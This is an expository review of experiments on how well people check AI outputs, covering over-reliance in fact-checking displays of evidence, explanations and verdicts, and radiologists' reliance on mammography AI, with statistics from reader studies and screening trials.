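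When the assistant finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed it. Of the 14 students who faced the same fault without an assistant, 13 diagnosed it correctly from the readings alone. The groups were small, but adding a wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy from 93% to 57%. Most of the students who went wrong had opened every reading they needed, so the number of readings opened no longer distinguished the students who caught the error from those who missed it.

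Students also checked somewhat less when checking took more effort. They completed 97.6% of the check when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and see how it responded. Students whose assistant would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis skipped the most of these harder checks. All three versions of the assistant gave the same diagnoses, so these students had no better reason than the others to trust them.

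Training with failures made people check more, but only the part of the system that had failed. The assistant in the 2008 experiment also raised alarms, and for half the students it failed to report two of the ten faults during training. The others were told only that failures were possible. When the assistant first missed a fault in the main session, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had seen it miss faults in training.

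By the second missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training. But students who had trained with missed alarms checked the assistant's diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students did, and were about as likely to follow the false diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment that showed the reverse pattern. Students who had encountered false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't monitor the system any more closely when no alarm was showing. Training should therefore include each kind of failure an overseer is supposed to catch, which is difficult for an AI system that can fail in ways nobody has thought of.

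The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that the bias affects both experts and novices. This is consistent with the experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate". Reducing one type of error from 80% to 18% is still a large effect, even in groups of about a dozen students.

### What the logs leave out

Click logs record only whether someone opened the evidence, which is the first of the four steps after access. Viewing times and eye-tracking can indicate whether they examined it, but cannot establish that they understood it.

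Designers can put the evidence on the screen from the start, so that users don't have to open it. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) did this with a chatbot for food scientists, which answered questions next to tables of the facts it had retrieved. They planted errors in the system, for example by reversing positive and negative associations between chemicals and diseases, and asked five graduate students to verify its answers. The students tended to anchor on the answer and trust the tables too much. Five people are too few to estimate how common this failure is, but a click log couldn't detect it, because the students had nothing to open.

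Logs can also miss successful checks. A reviewer may reject an answer because of something they already know, or because the answer contradicts itself. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions occurred in only three questions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. Participants could have noticed or missed the Brazil error without clicking on anything, so a record of clicks may not show who noticed it.

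## Controlled experiments that vary what the checker is shown

Researchers can test whether seeing the evidence changes people's answers, which click logs can't show, by giving different groups different parts of an AI's output and comparing how often each group is right. In the most detailed experiment of this kind, Jain and colleagues found that raters over-relied on an AI fact-checker when they saw its reasoning and verdicts, but not when they saw only its evidence.

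### Ten displays for the same task

Participants judged whether sentences from Google's chatbot were accurate. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from the chatbot's replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical one, from a reply about why some lakes are green, is that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the majority rating counted as the correct answer.

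The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for the task. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict as its answer. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached that verdict.

The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while crowdworkers without AI help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of several crowdworkers did better. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict on the other 1,638 sentences and sent the 280 to people. That raised overall accuracy to 89.3% before anyone received AI help.

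To find out whether AI help could improve the human ratings, they recruited ten groups of crowdworkers, with an average of 72 people in each and nobody in more than one:

- One group worked without AI help.
- One saw the AI's search results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected from them.
- Six saw different combinations of the AI's evidence and reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence score.
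- One saw two full sets of AI output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

People in all ten groups could also search the web, so even the group without AI help had access to evidence, though they had to find it themselves. The experiment therefore compares ways of delivering evidence, and doesn't show what happens when people have none.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

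An evidence-only display showed people the search results and quotations an AI had found but withheld its verdict, reasoning and confidence. People who used it were right on 73.3% of the 280 sentences, compared with 67.3% for people without AI help. (A figure caption in the paper gives the unassisted rate as 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts.) None of the other eight displays significantly improved overall accuracy.

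| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Chance the AI was right if the rater agreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 74% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 77% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 71% |

The 45% is estimated from that group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. The last column is calculated from the two before it and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences.

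The bottom two rows show that the evidence worked well by itself but did not protect people from a wrong verdict shown with it. Both groups saw search results and quotations. When the AI was wrong, the people who also saw its reasoning and verdicts rated far fewer cases correctly, and did significantly worse than people with no AI help.

It is less clear which part of the AI's output caused the over-reliance. Over-reliance was statistically significant when people saw verdicts with either the reasoning or a confidence score, but not when they saw the overall verdict alone or reasoning without verdicts. However, accuracy on cases the AI got wrong was also lower with those last two displays, and groups of about 70 people may be too small to detect a moderate effect.

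Two details of the full display may have made matters worse. The reasoning and verdicts appeared above the quotations, so some people may have made up their minds before they reached the evidence. Also, from the AI's runs that agreed with the majority verdict, the researchers displayed the one that scored highest on a model trained on human preferences. When the verdict was wrong, this could have selected the most convincing case for it.

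The evidence-only display made people more accurate and did not mislead them, but there is no clear evidence that it made them better at catching the AI's errors than they were without help. Nearly five points of its six-point gain in accuracy came from sentences the AI had right. On sentences the AI had wrong, accuracy rose only from 61.5% to 64.0%, not a significant change.

Less processed evidence did not help either. People who saw only the search results were right 68.7% of the time, about the same as people without AI help, and they took longer than any other group. The AI's selection of a few relevant quotations seems to be what helped. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to make oversight independent of the AI, because the AI chose the material that helped people most.

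People shown two opposed verdicts had the lowest accuracy, 64.9%, though the difference from working unaided was not significant. This display did not cause over-reliance, but it did not help when the AI was right. People may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers had also not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

### Paying people to be accurate

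On the cost-benefit account, a larger reward for accuracy should make people check more and over-rely less, as it did in the maze experiment. Jain and colleagues offered some crowdworkers a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Among people without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But among people who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts, the bonus did not reduce over-reliance, though it appeared to slow them down.

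This favours the rival account, in which the AI's answer changes how people interpret the evidence. It isn't decisive, because people who believed the AI was more accurate than they were could have followed it to earn the bonus. The groups who received both AI help and a bonus also did the task a week after the others.

### The combined system and practised raters

Jain and colleagues then repeated the evidence-only display with 264 people, to get several ratings of each sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using those votes for the 280 and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, or about 69 more correct answers out of 1,918.

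Some of the improvement over the 89.3% achieved without AI help may come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. The researchers also chose the 62% confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the system might do slightly worse on new ones.

Oversight also depends on which errors people have a chance to catch. The reported accuracies imply that the AI made about 236 errors, and that more than half of them, about 125, were among the 1,638 sentences that nobody reviewed. Routing uncertain cases to people improved accuracy efficiently, but no change to the display could help people catch errors in sentences that the AI was confident enough to keep from review.

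The benefit of the quotations also disappeared as people gained experience. In a later wave with the same pool of crowdworkers, people without AI help were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, up from 67.3%. Adding search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy significantly. Adding everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, reduced accuracy to 70.0%, significantly worse than working unaided.

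The AI's selection of evidence may have added little because practised raters had become good at finding evidence themselves. If so, evidence-only displays are most useful to people who are new to a task or whose task makes relevant evidence hard to find. Inexperience does not easily explain the harm from the full display, since these raters had practised and still did worse with it.

### Passages compared with explanations

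Si, Goyal and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, from a set of 200 that other people had written to be hard to verify. Half the claims were true. They told participants not to search the internet, so the unassisted group had no evidence at all, unlike the raters in the Google DeepMind experiment.

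There were five groups of 16 people. One saw only the claims. The others saw ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT that included a verdict, both the passages and the explanation, or two ChatGPT explanations arguing for and against the claim. ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table divides all five groups' results by whether that explanation was right, including for people who didn't see it:

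| What participants saw | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with an explanation (74%), and both were well above the 59% for people who saw only the claim. People were faster with the explanation, averaging 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 minutes with the passages. But people who saw only the explanation were wrong on nearly two thirds of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

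Adding the passages didn't solve the problem. People who had both the passages and ChatGPT's explanations took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, but they were right on only 43% of the claims ChatGPT got wrong, compared with 54% for people who had the passages alone. This difference is in the same direction as the Google DeepMind result, but it is imprecise because each participant saw only about four claims with a wrong explanation.

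When people rejected a wrong explanation, their reasons depended on what they were shown. Those who saw only the explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself (41% of cases), while those who also had the passages relied mainly on them (64%). The passages therefore gave people a better way to catch errors, but people did not catch significantly more of them.

For 18.5% of the claims, the passages also lacked at least some of the sentences needed for a full check, and participants did much worse on those claims. Showing people only the evidence can't help much if the search missed the decisive fact.

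### Recent experiments with source text

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared evidence with explanations in a different task. The researchers asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place. They had the AI write plausible false answers, so that about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the last saw only an AI's explanation.

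Overall accuracy was 86% with the article, 83% with the paragraphs and 81% with only the explanation, and the differences were not significant. But people accepted 71.5% of the answers with the article, 64.7% with the paragraphs and 86.5% with only the explanation. Based on those figures, they caught about 74% of the wrong answers with the article, about 81% with the paragraphs and about 40% with only the explanation.

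This is good evidence for the weak form of the assumption, because people who could see source text caught about twice as many errors as people who couldn't. The difference probably overstates how much access would help elsewhere. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the material, so the result applies only to people who looked at it. Some of the errors were also easy to recognise in the text, such as Alberta in place of Scotland. And the instructions told participants in the explanation group that they were reading another AI's check of the answer, although the researchers had asked that AI to justify the answer.

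People who saw the three-paragraph excerpts also accepted fewer of the correct answers, about 84% compared with about 91% for people who had the whole article. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when the excerpts didn't contain enough to confirm them. That was more of a problem for lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, than for a single fact such as a location.

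*Fake News and True News Assessment*, by Baiyere, Bauer and colleagues, found similar results without an AI verdict. It tested whether people judge news claims better when they get relevant evidence instead of a true-or-false label. According to Smith School of Business' *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation Work?*, clear, relevant evidence from the fact-checking site PolitiFact improved the judgments of more than 1,000 participants by six to seven percentage points. Weakly related evidence made them more doubtful. The benefit therefore depends on how well the evidence is selected, whoever selects it.

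AI summaries of evidence can also work well on average. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), crowdworkers who read summaries were about as accurate as those who read the original evidence, and made nearly twice as many judgments in the same time. But two groups can have the same average accuracy and still differ greatly on the cases where the AI's text is misleading, as the results from Irons and colleagues illustrate.

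### When explanations help

Explanations do not always increase over-reliance, and they made no significant difference to it in the experiment by Warren and colleagues.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found a clear benefit from showing people an AI's explanation. They gave 80 people ten logical reasoning questions each from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. People replaced 27.5% of the AI's wrong answers with the correct one when they saw only its answer, and 47.5% when they also saw its explanation. The explanation also raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%.

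A plausible reason is that an LSAT question, like a maze, contains everything needed to check the AI's reasoning, while a factual explanation may depend on a source the reader hasn't seen or a search that missed something.

Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles in which people worked out the missing panel in a pattern. People shown an AI explanation corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any display, though the differences between displays were not statistically significant. In a separate experiment with 27 people, explanations of such puzzles raised confidence without improving accuracy.

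These studies complicate the case against explanations, but they don't show that explanations work better than evidence alone, because neither the LSAT study nor the puzzle study included an evidence-only display. Even on the LSAT questions, people who saw explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Another option is for the AI to give arguments for several answers without recommending one. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this with 450 people, who chose which provision of German criminal law applied to an illegal social media post. Everyone could read the post. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against several provisions were more accurate than people who saw a single recommendation with a rationale. When the single recommendation was correct, people who saw it decided faster.

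Seeing arguments for and against an answer may also help people who can't check it at all. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. People accepted about 58% of the wrong answers when they saw an argument for the answer, and about 47% when they saw arguments for and against it. With only 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, that difference could easily be due to chance.

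Two-sided displays seem to make people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but in the experiment by Si and colleagues they also reduced accuracy from 87% to 73% on claims where the ordinary explanation was right.

### A lower standard of evidence

An AI's recommendation can change how much evidence people require without changing how well they distinguish true from false. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured these effects separately using word puzzles. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some people received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some could explore the AI's evidence and uncertainty but received no recommendation, and some worked alone.

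Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did people's ability to tell whether a theme was present. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme than people who worked alone did. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant change. They averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

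Some of the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found may have a similar cause. People who saw verdicts agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, as they would if they had become more willing to agree in general. The comparison is loose, because Benk and Miller measured willingness to report a theme, not to agree with the AI. If it holds, a designer could restore some caution by withholding the verdict, but would need something else to make people better at recognising errors.

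### When to withhold the verdict

When the AI is right, people benefit less from it if they can't see its verdict. In the Google DeepMind experiment, people who saw only the evidence were about seven percentage points less accurate than people who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict when the AI was right, and about 19 points more accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, withholding the reasoning and verdict improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 26% of the time.

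The AI was wrong on 39.5% of the 280 sentences, so the evidence-only display was the better choice there. If the AI were wrong on 10%, people would answer correctly about 78% of the time with the evidence-only display and 82% with the full one, while the AI alone would be right 90% of the time. These calculations assume that people would behave the same way on easier items, which they might not. But Jain and colleagues found that some other displays worked better than evidence alone when the AI was more confident.

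Overall accuracy counts a missed error and a wrongly rejected answer as equally bad, but an overseer usually wouldn't. If missing an error is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct answer, the break-even point falls from 26% to about 3%. The case for an evidence-only display is therefore strongest when errors are common or harmful, and when the reviewer's job is to find them rather than to produce the most correct answers per hour.

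It also depends on the AI supplying honest evidence. Jain and colleagues used a program to check that every quotation matched a search result word for word, so raters never saw invented quotations. A real quotation can still mislead if the AI cuts it short, as in the windmill example. An evidence-only display also doesn't fully hide the AI's opinion, since a reader who sees three supporting quotations can guess the verdict.

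The 64% accuracy on AI-wrong cases doesn't measure how well people would cope with misleading quotations. Jain and colleagues counted a case as AI-wrong whenever the final verdict was wrong, even if the quotations were relevant and correct. In some of those cases, the AI may have drawn the wrong conclusion from the right evidence, and a person could do better just by reading the quotations. Cases where both the quotations and the conclusion are wrong are harder, and the experiment didn't separate them out.

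### Accuracy and careful reading

Even a real gain in accuracy doesn't show how carefully people read. With the quotations, the error rate on cases where the AI was right fell from 28.7% to 20.7%, a drop of about 28%. Everyone might have skimmed the quotations and benefited a little, or about a quarter of the raters might have read closely enough to avoid every error while the others ignored the quotations. Both would produce the same average.

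Skimming can be enough when the AI is right, because the gist of its quotations will usually point to the correct answer. It is much less useful when the answer depends on a date or a qualification in the middle of a passage. The participants were also crowdworkers screened for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking, so some may have read carefully and still misunderstood.

Time spent is a poor substitute for directly measuring whether people check the evidence. Every form of AI help made raters slower in the Google DeepMind experiment, but a slow rater may be reading closely, following links or struggling with the layout. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the correlation between a participant's average time and accuracy was only about 0.1. A more informative experiment would give everyone quotations that look supportive but contain one detail that refutes the claim, then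 ask participants what was in them. People who had only skimmed the quotations would probably miss that detail.

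## Radiology: the evidence is always on the screen

Radiologists have to open a scan to assess it, so the evidence is always in front of them. That makes radiology a good place to study the later steps of checking: examining the part that matters, recognising an error and acting on it. Researchers do this with reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a set of past scans, often once with an AI system's output and once without. The readers do the same job unaided in their daily work, so it is hard to blame their failures on a lack of skill. The researchers also know the right answers, because tissue tests confirmed the cancers and the women counted as healthy had no cancer diagnosis in the following two or three years.

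Reader studies report sensitivity together with specificity, the share of healthy women whom readers clear, because a reader could reach 100% sensitivity by calling every woman back for more tests. Readers' rate of catching the AI's errors is their sensitivity on cancers it missed and their specificity on healthy women it flagged.

### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

An early experiment found very large effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

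| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job.

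The table compares mammograms that had right suggestions with those that had wrong ones, rather than readings with and without AI. Some of the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been hard to categorise anyway. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Inexperienced radiologists differed most from their colleagues when the suggested category was too high, and following that advice leads to unnecessary tests.

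A trial with pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, shows why assisted readings should be compared with unaided ones. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those (78%). That percentage would overstate over-reliance, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only the other 12 diagnoses changed from correct to incorrect.

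Without aid, the pathologists were wrong in at least 81 of the 120 readings, so they were right in at most 39. Wrong advice made them lose 12 correct diagnoses, which is a small number but about 31% or more of those they would otherwise have made.

### When the software misses the cancer

Taib and colleagues could compare readings of every mammogram with and without the software, because the same ten readers had already assessed them all unaided. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The 60 cases were 40 cancers and 20 healthy women. The software marked 26 of the cancers and missed 14. It wrongly flagged 14 of the healthy women and correctly left six unmarked.

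The sample included only 14 cancers that the software missed. A typical reader caught about ten of them alone and five or six with the software, as median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The software also raised false alarms on 14 healthy women. A typical reader cleared three of them alone and five or six with the software, as median specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

The second result is odd if readers simply follow the software, because they should have called back more of the women it flagged. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone. Only two did when they used the software, even though it had put three marks on the images.

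One interpretation is that experts are good at dismissing false alarms but bad at noticing omissions. Readers can check a marked spot directly, but they have to search the whole image to find something the AI missed. Taib and colleagues lean towards this view and recommend that vendors focus on reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false alarms on their own.

But readers who "rejected" the false alarm on that mammogram may have been agreeing with the software. It rated each region from 0 to 100 and marked any that scored 10 or more. The three marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10. A reader who saw a suspicious shadow might have taken a score of 35 out of 100 as reassurance. If so, the rise in specificity would be another effect of deference.

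### A test with too many cancers

An experiment with the same software supports the idea that readers adopt its level of caution. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists read them without AI and, six weeks later, with it. The researchers also had other radiologists' decisions from the original screenings.

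| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The study radiologists caught far more cancers than the original radiologists, but also raised many more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually realised that the set contained many cancers and became more willing to flag doubtful cases, which is the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. The researchers had set the AI's threshold for a positive result at 40, to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening. When the AI's results were on screen, the study radiologists' sensitivity and specificity moved closer to the AI's.

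This matters for the result from Taib and colleagues because 40 of the 60 women in the study had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. That may have made the readers unusually willing to flag cases in the first round. If so, they would have caught fewer than 71% of the 14 cancers in a clinic without AI, and part of the fall to 39% was a return to their normal habits.

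Even so, the Swedish radiologists missed 39 cancers with AI that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had missed. In their individual readings, they withdrew a flag 168 times and added one only six times. About a third of the withdrawn flags were on women who had cancer.

All but seven of the 168 flags the radiologists withdrew were on cases they had originally put in BI-RADS category 3, the least suspicious of the flagged categories. They rarely withdrew a flag on something that had looked clearly malignant or showed several signs of cancer. So they kept their own judgment where the evidence was strong and deferred to the AI on many borderline cases. That is sensible when the AI is good at borderline cases, but it gives little protection against the AI missing a subtle tumour.

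Both experiments also had everyone read without AI first, so any other change between the rounds, such as readers becoming more wary of false alarms, would look like an effect of the software. Practice alone is unlikely to make experts miss more cancers, but it could change how readily they flag a case. Randomising the order would have separated such changes from the effect of the software.

The software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, because the researchers had selected cases to include its mistakes. The results can therefore show what readers do when the software is wrong, but not how often it is wrong in practice. Readers who noticed so many errors might also have trusted the software less than they would at work. But Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers had little experience of using AI, and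 readers who know a system's weak points might do better.

### What eye movements can show

Eye-tracking could help settle whether readers stopped looking or looked and judged differently. Taib and colleagues favour the first explanation, attributing the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" when the software failed to highlight the right area.

The measured change in gaze, from 0.47 fixations per second to 0.44, is very small for that explanation. Readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no marks, so the difference is less than one fixation per case at that pace. Losing one fixation could matter if it would have landed on the tumour, but this would have to happen in a great many readings to account for a 32-point fall in sensitivity.

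Readers' fixations were also slightly shorter with the software, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56, for the healthy women it wrongly flagged. (AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false alarms.) Taib and colleagues interpret the shorter fixations as a more superficial look at the marks. Yet readers became more accurate on these cases, so less looking went with better decisions on the false alarms but worse decisions on the missed cancers.

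Readers' eye movements did not change on cases where the software was right. This is hard to explain if people search less when they see no marks, because the absence of marks doesn't show them whether the software missed a cancer or correctly found nothing. But the test set included only six healthy women whose images the software left unmarked, which is probably too few to detect such a small change.

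These numbers fit a change in how readers judge what they see at least as well as a change in how they search. Even without AI, Kundel and Nodine's radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed. A reader who sees a faint shadow, notices that the software hasn't marked it and decides it's harmless would leave almost the same gaze record as one who reports it. A fixation rate for the whole image can't distinguish between the two explanations.

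Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), measured radiologists' gaze at the tumour and found that they read mammograms more accurately with AI. Twelve radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without AI that scored suspicious regions. The average area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect reading scores 1. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but either change could have been due to chance.

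With AI, the radiologists looked at the tumour region for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast's area instead of 11.1%, and total reading time hardly changed. They had moved some of their attention from the rest of the breast to the places the AI flagged as suspicious.

Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and on average it was, but the benefit depends on the AI marking the right place. A tumour the AI misses is in the part of the breast that readers now cover less. The two eye-tracking experiments are therefore compatible, since the same shift of attention could help with the cancers an AI marks and hurt with those it doesn't. Averages over all 75 cancers can't show whether it did hurt, because marked cancers make up most of the 75.

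Scores, like marks, can redirect attention. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Gommers suggests that low scores reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases, while high scores prompted a second look. This is a good use of limited time if the scores are reliable, but it also means that radiologists are least likely to catch an error in the cases that the AI rates most likely to be normal.

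People can look at an image less without making worse decisions. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, tracked the eye movements of eight trainee doctors and medical students as they reported on 35 chest X-rays in each of three formats: free text, a blank template, and a template already filled in by AI. With the AI-filled template, they made 97 rapid eye movements and took 25 seconds per X-ray, compared with 205 movements and 88 seconds when they wrote free text. Their accuracy rose from 77% to 82%.

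Most of the reduction in eye movements came from the template itself, since readers made 123 eye movements even with a blank one. Accuracy improved mainly when the AI filled in the template. Readers' agreement with a panel of experts, where 1 is perfect, was 0.60 with the blank template and 0.71 with the AI-filled one.

The AI alone scored 0.81. Khoobi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that readers engaged critically with the AI's suggestions. The readers must have changed some of them, but on average their changes moved the reports further from the experts' view. The reports would have been more accurate if the readers had just approved the suggestions, yet someone who counted overrides as a sign of good oversight would have rated these readers well.

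### Heatmaps

Some radiology software shows a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the model's output. This is meant to make the software's advice easier to check. The heatmap directs the reader to part of the raw evidence, but isn't raw evidence itself.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first without AI, then with AI recommendations, and then with both recommendations and heatmaps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

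When readers saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. The rates were almost the same when readers gave their own opinion first and could then revise it. Heatmaps helped the least experienced radiologists most, reducing their rate from 41.7% to 20.0%. Even the most experienced still followed about one altered recommendation in six.

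Halving over-reliance would be a major improvement, but two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect. The radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, after they had seen every mammogram twice and practised with the AI. The AI's errors were also artificial. If the researchers changed the recommendation but left the heatmap as the model had produced it, the two would sometimes have conflicted, and an attentive radiologist could have noticed. When a model makes a real mistake, its heatmap and recommendation come from the same faulty assessment, so the heatmap may well support the mistake.

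Pesapane is cautious about heatmaps despite this result. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he writes that a heatmap indicates "where, not why" and can make a wrong assessment more convincing. A heatmap should also help more with false alarms than with missed tumours. If the AI flags a healthy breast, the heatmap shows the reader which spot to inspect and dismiss. If the AI overlooks a tumour, the heatmap is unlikely to highlight it, and the reader must still search the rest of the image.

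### How screening can improve while readers miss the AI's errors

Large studies of real screening programmes have produced much better results for AI than the experiments on its errors might suggest. A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that 1,000 women in a screening programme have cancer, and the AI marks 900 of the cancers and misses 100. Suppose also that readers working alone catch 80% of the 900, and that the marks raise this to 90%. For the 100 that the AI misses, we can use the rates from the experiment by Taib and colleagues.

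| | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers the AI marks | 720 | 810 |
| 100 cancers the AI misses | 71 | 39 |
| All 1,000 | 791 | 849 |

With AI, readers miss 32 more of the cancers it overlooked but catch 90 more of those it marked. The programme therefore finds 58 more cancers overall, even though its readers are worse at catching the AI's mistakes. At these rates, AI would improve total detection as long as it missed fewer than about 24% of cancers.

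The best evidence on overall results comes from the Swedish trial MASAI, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious findings and sorted the mammograms by risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one radiologist read most of the others.

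Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

MASAI also measured interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after readers had cleared the woman's mammogram. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed would often be among them. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely, because the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

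This is reassuring about the programme as a whole, but it doesn't show how well radiologists checked the AI, because the trial changed the marks, the sorting and the number of readers at once. A cancer in the low-risk group might be missed because the radiologist relied on the score, or because there was no second radiologist.

Checking matters most for the cancers that an AI rates as low risk, and these are not always rare. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version of a commercial model gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that Norway's screening programme had detected, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. The first figure is high partly because it counts only cancers that human readers had found, and many of the cancers that readers miss are also hard for the AI.

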